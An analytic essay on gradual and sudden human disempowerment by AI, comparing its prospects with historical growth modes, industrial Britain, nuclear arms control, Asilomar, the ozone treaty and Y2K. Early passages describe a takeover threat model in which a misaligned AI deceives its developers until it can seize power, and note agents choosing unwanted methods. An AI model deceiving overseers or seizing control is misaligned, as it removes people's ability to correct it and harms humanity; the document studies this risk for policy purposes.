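Earlier machines could run unattended, but they did not decide what to do. A person using a calculator decides what to calculate and what the answer means. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI differs from earlier automation because it can increasingly make such decisions as well as carry out the task. An AI agent given an aim, such as reducing a firm's shipping costs, breaks the task into steps and tries another method if the first fails. It may also choose a method that nobody wanted, as agents did in several incidents in 2026.

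Corporations and states are already powerful agents that pursue aims and outlive their members. But they consist of people, who can refuse orders or go on strike. An AI system that was more capable than people and did not need them would be a new kind of agent.

Researchers disagree about what losing control to such agents would mean. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviews their definitions and describes three forms of disempowerment that Bales identified. AI systems might dominate people by exercising power over them, or incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want. They might also disenfranchise people by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future, which could happen even if everyone were rich and comfortable.

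In a sudden loss of control, a misaligned AI deceives its developers until it is strong enough to win, then seizes a decisive advantage, so there would be an identifiable system to blame and a moment when people lost control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent or defining event.

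### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody is steering them. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

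In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it, mainly with money they earn by working. If AI did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and firms would have less reason to supply what workers want.

Governments rely on citizens for taxes and soldiers. States that live off oil revenue rely on them less, and tend to be less responsive to them. An AI-powered state might not need human police either, and would then have no officers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Culture has had a similar safeguard, since ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to die out too. Ideas that spread among AI systems would not face that limit.

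Attempts to fix one of these systems can weaken another. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. A business or country that insisted on human decisions might also lose out to competitors that did not. This account does not require anyone to plot against humanity, and each AI system could follow its instructions faithfully.

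The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay prosperous but have less and less say. It compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can no longer afford basic necessities.

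*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats people's loss of influence as permanent only if they never again have a realistic way to recover it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen if AI-run security forces could stop any uprising before it began.

The warning signs might also be weak. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cautions that people may not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. In a simplified economic model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI can do every task, so people who relied on wages as a warning would see no sign of trouble for years.

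The weakest part of the argument is the step from widespread automation to people having almost no economic role. Labour's share of the American economy stayed roughly constant through the arrival of electricity and computers, and AI would have to break that long pattern for this to happen. If some valuable work still needs people, they will keep part of their bargaining power.

The evidence so far that people hand decisions to AI is mostly about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases in which a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In some, users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word,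 and a few later regretted it.

In separate data from users who rated Claude's answers, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also rated these conversations more positively than average. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why cases increased, though a change in who chose to leave ratings may be part of the reason. The study shows that people sometimes willingly hand over personal decisions. It is not evidence that humanity is losing influence over its institutions, the much more permanent and widespread loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

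### The case that AI will remain a tool

People may also resist. Jedlička criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for including feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that slows it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to obtain rules on AI. The workers AI displaces today are often highly skilled and may organise better than the textile workers did. Countries also differ in their laws and labour protections, so AI is unlikely to spread everywhere at the same speed or in the same way.

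Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. On this view, AI will remain a tool as long as people choose what it may do. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect that limiting what AI systems may do will keep them under human control. Agents' reliability is also improving slowly, which gives firms a reason to keep people in charge.

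This is a good argument against treating disempowerment as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because an irreversible decision may be sensible for each firm and harmful for everyone together. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect, and he expects that resistance to AI might lead to serious conflict. Differences between countries offer better protection, as long as cautious countries can withstand competition from the rest.

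Lock-in is possible even if AI remains a tool, because a dictator could use perfectly obedient AI to replace disobedient soldiers.

### Which problems can wait for better AI

Some people who expect superintelligence see little point in preparing for anything except alignment. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, making all other preparation useless, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this reasoning for some problems. Searching by hand for new drugs, for example, helps only until AI can search much faster.

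More generally, a problem can wait if:

date when people can use AI's help + time needed to carry out the solution ≤ date when it is too late

Suppose, hypothetically, that AI will be able to help negotiate a treaty in 2032, but the treaty must be in force by 2035 and will take five years to ratify and set up. Waiting for AI's help would delay the treaty until 2037, so negotiators have to start by 2030 with whatever help they have.

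Some dangers arrive before more advanced AI can help people deal with them. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and could then control any superintelligence that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because an AI can take power more easily with the help of people who already have some.

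Other opportunities to act will also end early. AI researchers can influence companies by refusing to work for reckless ones, but they will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs. The norms that countries are already setting for autonomous weapons could affect how many they build later. The last major international agreement on outer space has gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so rules made before an intelligence explosion could easily still be in force during it.

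Institutions take time to build even when everyone agrees on the design. AI could draft a treaty in seconds, but parliaments might still take just as long to ratify it. Officials also need training, and because their terms usually last for years, the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may well have taken office long before.

Preparation can also change when decisions have to be made and when AI can help with them. Countries could agree not to send probes to settle other star systems for now, which would leave more time to decide who should own those systems. Governments could also make AI help available sooner. In early 2025, British and American civil servants working in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

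Acting early is also risky, because people who write rules before they understand a technology may leave their successors with bad ones. This is a reason to prefer temporary bans and agreements with a review date over detailed rules meant to last for generations.

### Sharing power before the winner is known

Some agreements to share power are possible only while no one knows who will develop superintelligence first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China, which could agree in advance that whichever country develops it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything.

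Both options give the country 20 percent on average. The certain share is more attractive if each additional gain matters less than the one before. One simple way to represent this is to set the value, or utility, of a share equal to its square root:

- A certain 20 percent share is worth √0.20, or about 0.45.
- A 20 percent chance of everything is worth 0.20 × √1 + 0.80 × √0 = 0.20.

The certain share is worth more than twice as much. On the same assumption, a side with probability p of winning should accept any certain share larger than p². The weaker side, with a 20 percent chance, gains from any share above 4 percent, and the stronger side, with an 80 percent chance, gains from any share above 64 percent. That leaves 32 percent of the total to bargain over. In general, the fraction left to bargain over is 2p(1 − p), which shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain.

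| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other side would accept | Room for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| 80 percent | 64 percent | 4 percent | 32 percent |
| 95 percent | about 90 percent | 0.25 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 100 percent | 100 percent | nothing | none |

The result depends on the square-root assumption. A government that valued every additional share equally would gain nothing from the deal, and one that cared only about total victory would reject it. An agreement might still appeal to either government if it made a reckless race less likely.

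The larger difficulty is that the winner would have a strong reason to break its promise. An AI-enforced treaty of the kind MacAskill describes for Forethought might prevent this, but each side would first need a reliable way to inspect the other's systems. The treaty would also be a form of lock-in, so both sides would need to be confident in its terms before giving up the ability to change them.

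The same problem of timing exists within countries. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules that prevent any person or small group from taking complete control of the government. Once specific people expect to gain that much power from AI, they will have a reason to oppose those rules and more means to block them.

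## Comparisons with agriculture, industry and the record of economic growth

Economic growth has sped up at least twice, first when people took up farming and then when they industrialized. If AI speeds it up again, the transition will have precedents, and whether it is new will depend on how it differs from them.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes these changes as switches between "growth modes". In each mode, the world's output doubles at a fixed interval until a faster mode takes over. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits such a model to estimates reaching back two million years. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article in IEEE Spectrum ten years later, gives rounded figures. The last column of the table converts his doubling times into growth over a 60-year life.

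| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings so far | Growth in 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 9 | 0.02 percent |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | 5 percent |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 | 16-fold |

Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so early growth meant more people rather than richer ones. Nobody in the farming era could have noticed growth of 5 percent in a lifetime among the wars and bad harvests. By Hanson's account, the switches were also slow, with the one to farming taking a few millennia and the one to industry a few centuries. Each took less time than the previous economy had needed to double its output once. If that pattern held again, the next switch would take less than 15 years, and one generation would see all of it for the first time.

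Hanson suggests that a faster mode of growth may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Very few inventions start a new mode. World output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and he finds no sign that computers or any other single technology changed the pace. He expects the next mode to come from machines that can replace human labour, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

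The last two switches made growth about 250 and 60 times as fast. If another switch had an effect in that range, a doubling time of 15 years would fall to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own estimates are shorter, at a week to a month in the article and 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the earlier paper. In that paper, he treats the industrial transition as still under way and estimates that it is heading towards a doubling time of 6.3 years.

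These forecasts are less precise than they look. Hanson also tried a simpler model that fits the history almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. It gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. When he fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred one predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The date of the next switch is even harder to forecast. His preferred model would have put it in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming.

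### How growth can speed itself up

Hanson's modes describe when growth changed, but they say little about why. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offers a mechanism with three links:

1. More output feeds more people.
2. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once without using it up.
3. Better ideas raise output.

If technology limits how many people the land can feed, and more people improve technology faster, the growth rate of population is proportional to its size:

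growth rate of P = c × P

Here P is population and c is a constant. In ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same, so each doubling takes equally long. In Kremer's model, the growth rate doubles whenever the population does, so the next doubling takes half the time. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the following ones take 500, 250, 125 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

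To test this, Kremer compared societies that had no contact with one another. *More people, more ideas*, a summary of his paper, lists the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Larger regions had denser populations, which suggests that larger populations had developed better technology. But five regions are a small sample, and larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to farm, which could explain the same pattern.

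Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, applied a more general version to world output since 10,000 BCE:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

In this equation, y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, it follows Kremer's rule. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55. Each doubling then takes about 68 percent as long as the one before, so if one took 20 years, the next would take about 14 and the one after that about 9. The entire infinite series of doublings would take about 63 years.

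He also added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, and ran the model thousands of times. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) gives the same median.

Roodman does not expect infinite output and takes this result as a sign that the model omits something that will matter later, such as the time inventions take to spread. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. The model also fits the modern period badly. It assigns a low probability to growth as fast as that of the nineteenth century, and since 1990 the economy has grown more slowly than it predicts.

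### Why acceleration stopped, and how AI might restart it

The first link in Kremer's chain broke when richer people began to have fewer children. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended the historical trend and jokingly predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

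Davidson (2021) uses this change to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years (*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). He argues in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that new ideas become harder to find, so even constant growth needs an exponentially growing population. For growth to accelerate, extra output has to lead to extra people, and it no longer does.

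With AI, more output could again lead to more workers. A company can spend its income on more chips and run more copies of a system on them, much as earlier societies used extra food to support more people. If those copies can do research and most other work, they produce more ideas and more output, which can pay for more copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in a decade relies on the step from AI workers to ideas. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, an economy that doubled much faster than every 10 to 20 years would need radical changes in fertility, unless machines could replace human labour.

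Roodman illustrates the full loop with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Suppose one generation doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows from 2 to 6 and output rises to 36, a ninefold increase compared with fourfold in the previous generation.

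Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. He calculates that Roodman's model gives a 50 percent chance of growth reaching that rate by 2043. But the model does not account for AI, so this figure shows only what happens if the old acceleration resumes. Whether it can resume depends on how much human work AI can do. If people remain necessary for an important part of production, their limited number will slow the rest.

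### Steady acceleration or a few jumps

The historical case for acceleration also depends on figures for periods when almost nobody counted people or goods. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued a long trend of acceleration. A single jump fits the evidence at least as well. He could not rule out plain exponential growth in the population figures up to 1700, and he does not trust those figures.

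Replying in the discussion of the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that a modest error could remove much of the evidence that growth accelerated. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is much more plausible and no longer suggests acceleration.

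Christiano still prefers steady acceleration with random ups and downs. A model with three modes has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong, yet he thinks it fits the period since 1500 badly. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries need not follow a neat curve, and that growth after 1500 owed a good deal to an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas. He finds it easy to believe that farming and industrial economies worked differently, since farming economies had few educated people and almost no organised research, and got most of their energy from plants and animals.

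England has better records. *When Did Growth Begin?* estimates that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, then grew by 2 percent per decade until 1800 and by 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. The long period without growth is hard to reconcile with a theory of steady acceleration, although England had only a small share of the world's people and ideas.

Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, even though any value above 0 makes growth accelerate without limit. Roodman also accepts that growth may have come in jumps, but points out that Hanson's jumps lead to an equally dramatic forecast. Karnofsky agrees, writing in *A note on historical economic growth* that separate growth modes would somewhat weaken his own case without overturning it.

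The choice between the two theories matters more than these replies suggest. If growth accelerates by itself, a slow period is a pause, and history gives some reason to expect another acceleration. If each jump needed its own cause, two past jumps give little idea of when to expect a third, and a forecast has to be based on what AI can do. Christiano favours acceleration, but concludes from history only "maybe, maybe not". That conclusion is enough to reject the assumption that growth must continue as it has since 1950, but not to predict when it will change.

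### Why present growth cannot last

MacAskill's point that growth near the present rate must be brief depends much less on ancient data. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky calculates that 8,200 years of growth at 2 percent would make the economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, while the galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. People would have to sustain "multiple economies as big as today's entire world economy per atom", or about six using his highest estimate of the number of atoms.

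Karnofsky wrote a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, in response to some readers who objected that creativity could keep making life better without using more material. The objection has some force, because economic output measures value rather than matter. Karnofsky grants that such an economy is imaginable, but thinks it would require a far greater transformation than any in history. The objection is weaker against a similar calculation he cites about energy. If energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, within 2,500 years it would equal the output of every star in the galaxy.

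He describes three ways the present growth rate could end. Growth could slow to stagnation, a catastrophe could destroy the economy, or growth could accelerate until it reached physical limits. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would take about 20.

The limits of the galaxy allow at most about 80 more centuries of growth at the present rate, but that rate need not end soon or suddenly. Growth could decline from 2 percent to zero over a thousand years, too gradually for any generation to notice much. The limits suggest that this era is remarkable, but they are no evidence for the further claim in Karnofsky's series of essays that AI may cause an explosion in growth this century. His argument that this could be the "most important century" depends on that claim.

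### Wages and laws in industrial Britain

Long-run growth figures show little of what a transition is like for the people in it. The British Industrial Revolution is the best-documented case. The economic historian Robert Allen compares estimates in which output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. He calls this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in the 1840s. Wages caught up only after 1840, by which time someone who had started work in 1780 was probably dead. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent.

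Other economists dispute the size and cause of the gap. The US think tank ITIF (2020) cites Nicholas Crafts's figures, in which wages rose by 12 percent and output per worker by 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. That period ends twenty years before Allen's, which may explain part of the difference. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, also finds that workers' share of national income changed little.

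That finding is compatible with slow wage growth, because there are two ways to adjust wages for prices. Employers compare wages with the price of what they sell, such as cloth, while workers compare them with the price of what they buy, such as bread. Wages roughly kept up with productivity by the first measure but fell behind by the second. *When Did Growth Begin?* attributes the stagnant wages to rapid population growth, which increased the number of people competing for work.

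On Crafts's figures, output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830, a rate at which it would take more than 170 years to double, so there was also little gain to share. Much of the delay in workers' gains may therefore have occurred because the machines took time to raise output.

Laws followed slowly too. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, and the table counts the years from then.

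| Year | Change in the law | Years since 1771 |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Parliament sets rules for apprentices in cotton mills but provides no paid inspectors | 31 |
| 1832 | Manchester and Birmingham get their own members of Parliament, though most workers still cannot vote | 61 |
| 1833 | Parliament bans children under nine from most textile mills and creates paid factory inspectors | 62 |
| 1847 | Parliament limits women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day | 76 |
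| 1867 | Many working men in towns gain the vote | 96 |
| 1918 | Almost all men and many women over 30 can vote | 147 |

The gap between the 1802 and 1833 laws shows how long a rule can exist before anyone enforces it properly. Institutions were slow, but mill owners also profited from long hours, and the people who suffered from them had no vote. A modern democracy has labour statistics, permanent regulators and voters who can punish a government for ignoring them, so it could act sooner, and it would have to if AI changed the economy in a decade or two.

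### What carries over to AI

Some features of the industrial transition are likely to return with AI. Firms had to reorganise their work to benefit from new machines, as American factories later did with electric motors, and AI users face the same task. The gains may again arrive late and go to some people long before others. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gives the example of the car, which raised the wages of machinists and designers but lowered those of saddle makers and stable hands.

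The transition to advanced AI may be faster than industrialization was. Britain had decades to notice that children were working in mills and to try weak laws before passing stronger ones. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, governments will again have that time. If the growth models are right about AI, the economy could double several times before a parliament finished fixing the flaws in its first law.

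The other is the need for human labour. Hanson pictures all tasks as a landscape, with those that people do best on high ground and those that machines do best under water. As machines improve, the water rises. So far it has covered a few tasks at a time and made the remaining ones more valuable, which is why wages could eventually rise along with productivity. But if most human work lies on a wide plateau, a small further rise would flood nearly all of it at once. People might keep a few jobs, such as those in which customers want to deal with a person. If machines took over even those, Hanson expects wages to fall too low for most people to live on, while owners of land and machines became enormously rich.

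The forecasts of explosive growth assume that machines can replace people in most work, because only then can more output again lead to more workers and so to more ideas. British wages caught up after 1840 in an economy that still needed workers. If AI leaves people with enough essential work, growth will probably be slower, and the British experience will be a better guide to what happens to their pay.

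## Comparisons with nuclear weapons, epidemics and encounters between unequal societies

Farming and industry are useful precedents for rapid growth, but they are of little use for assessing the other premises. Nobody tried to halt the Industrial Revolution for fear that it would end civilisation, and steam engines had no aims of their own. Writers on AI therefore also compare it with dangerous technologies that governments tried to control, hazards that experts predicted, and encounters between groups of very unequal power.

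### A test for analogies

An analogy supports a prediction only if the two cases share a specific feature, that feature helped to cause the outcome in the earlier case, and no difference between the cases cancels its effect. The comparison of AI with electric motors meets these conditions only in part. Offices adopting AI have to reorganise their work, as factories did when they adopted electric motors, but they have no old steam equipment to replace.

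A comparison that fails this test can still shape policy. In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, including "brain", "black box", "weapon" and "the new electricity". He argues that the choice of analogy affects what engineers build, which experts study the results, which problems reach politicians and how courts apply the law. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons draws attention to arms races between states, while comparing it to electricity draws attention to industry and inequality. Calling AI a "product" suggests regulating it under ordinary product-safety rules, which do not cover dangers that arise during development.

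In a 2011 experiment that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, and people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. But most of the second group still preferred policing, so the effect has limits.

Maas recommends asking which features a comparison emphasises, which it hides, and what other comparison could have been used, rather than looking for one correct metaphor. These questions can expose a bias, but the causal test is still needed to decide whether a prediction is credible. American leaders thought about Vietnam in terms of the 1938 Munich agreement or the Korean War, but, as the Rockefeller Foundation points out, the lead-up to Vietnam differed from both.

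### Why international control of the atomic bomb failed

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this episode for lessons about later technologies, including AI.

The offer began with a report that a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department in March 1946. They thought inspections alone would not stop countries from building bombs, so they proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous atomic work. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed.

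President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. On 14 June Baruch told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that its members had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a rival plan.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The Soviet Union reveals its atomic resources, and the United States gives up its bombs only later | Every country destroys its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect |
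| Control | The Atomic Development Authority owns or manages dangerous activities | Two UN committees exchange information and check compliance |
| Punishment | Swift penalties, possibly including atomic attack, with no veto in the Security Council | Each country punishes violations under its own laws, and the veto remains |

Each plan required the other side to take the largest risk first. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, observed that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before the United States decided whether to proceed. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for his plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

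Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes would each have been enough to prevent agreement. The deepest was a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to what its leaders considered an intolerable threat. Stalin had also committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected a long monopoly. But the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the world's stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

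Negotiators also made mistakes. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, although critics pointed out that it hardly mattered, since countries facing a serious violation could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough, and think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as a balance of military power that made an even bargain easier to reach. Their view fits the earlier calculation that rivals have the most room to agree when neither knows who will win, because by 1946 only one side had the bomb.

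The conflict between transparency and security probably applies to AI too. A government that let foreign inspectors examine its most advanced military models might reveal how to copy or defeat them. But the nuclear case is a single episode, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against treating its outcome as the main evidence. The outcome might have been different if Stalin had died in 1945, for example. They find it more useful to study how officials reasoned at each stage.

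The episode is also evidence that governments will consider radical ideas in a crisis. No other weapon of the 1940s prompted proposals as intrusive as these, which came after a devastating war and the destruction of two cities. Governments may have to make decisions about AI without such a clear demonstration of its danger.

### Whether AI can be controlled like uranium

By 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had proposed an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to WiredGov's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that the writer Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Specialists have objected to such proposals. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that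 nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for particular industries.

Several of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. States ran and paid for early atomic research, whereas private companies develop most AI and sell it around the world. Satellites and seismometers can detect missile sites and bomb tests, but a dangerous model may look like any other software running in a data centre. A nuclear power gains little from more bombs once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack. There is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, so competitors have less reason to slow down.

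One argument for comparing advanced AI with nuclear weapons is that both depend on scarce materials. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that advanced AI needs specialised chips much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. It adds that the important similarities end there, because nuclear programmes divide fairly sharply into civil and military and AI does not. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software might help engineers repair it or criminals exploit it.

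Chips pass the first two parts of the test, since scarce material slowed the spread of the bomb. The comparison is weakened by the fact that anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it, while every new bomb needs its own supply of uranium. Controls on chips can delay the training of new models and limit how many copies run, but they cannot recall a model already public.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner therefore recommends using "adaptation buffers", the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to almost everyone. Governments could use that time to strengthen their defences instead of trying to keep the capability secret forever.

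Export controls also only partly explain why just nine countries have nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* attributes this mainly to most countries weighing the advantages and disadvantages and deciding against the bomb. Far fewer would decide against advanced AI, because they would lose medicines and productivity as well as weapons. Countries might still give up particular uses, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

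The nuclear comparison still supports a case for limited agreements. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one authority a monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the US–Soviet SALT arms talks, which limited some weapons and prepared the way for deeper cuts. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), however, LaRoche and Panda consider domestic regulation more urgent than international frameworks.

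### Technologies that people restrained or repaired in time

In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged riskier. For some experiments they required bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned these safeguards into rules in 1976 and relaxed them in later years as evidence of safety accumulated.

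Most of the researchers at Asilomar worked in universities and depended on public grants, so the agencies that funded their experiments could also set conditions. Almost none of them had a product to sell yet. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was secretly building a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. Asilomar is therefore a precedent for preventing accidents among cooperative scientists, but not for restraining military rivals.

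The Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, bound governments and large companies. It was signed in 1987, thirteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The first version only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required them to stop, and every UN member eventually joined. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

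Several features made this possible. A small number of chemical companies produced most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch to substitutes. The treaty also let members tighten its limits as the science improved, so they could start before they agreed on everything.

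| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Ozone | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people to persuade | A small research community | A few large producers | A few leading companies, with others close behind |
| Someone with leverage | Public funders | Governments that could restrict trade | Governments that control the supply of chips |
| Low cost of restraint | A delay to some experiments | Substitutes that companies could sell | Lost income, and perhaps lost military power |
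| Agreement on the danger | Enough to justify caution | Strong, and measurable | Weak for the gravest risks |

AI partly meets the first two conditions. It also has insiders asking for restraint, as Berg's group did. The Washington Free Beacon reports that thousands of AI company employees have signed a letter urging the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But these employees work for companies that compete for customers and investment, which puts them in a very different position from a university biologist in 1975. The most serious difference is that restraint would mean giving up more, because nobody has a harmless substitute for highly capable AI.

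### Hazards that experts saw coming

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive memory by storing only the last two digits of each year. Many systems would therefore have read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculated ages, debts or delivery dates. Organisations spent years finding and repairing the affected code. The Commerce Department estimated that this cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that experts had exaggerated the danger.

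The quiet New Year was almost no evidence of whether the defect had been serious, because successful preparation and needless preparation have nearly the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a quiet New Year was 95 percent if the defect was serious and engineers repaired it, and 99 percent if it was trivial. A quiet New Year then multiplies the odds that the defect was serious by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, which hardly changes them.

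Better evidence comes from places that prepared less and from the faults that engineers found. Countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less than the United States and had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But engineers found real errors when they set the clocks on test systems forward. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that still had the date fault gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of Down's syndrome.

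The year 2000 problem was also unusually easy to prepare for. It had a known cause and a fixed date, engineers could test a repair in advance, and each company had a selfish reason to fix its own systems. Preparation for AI has none of these advantages in full. As with the year 2000 problem, it is difficult to judge preparation for AI by its results, so it will be hard to reward officials who prevent an AI disaster.

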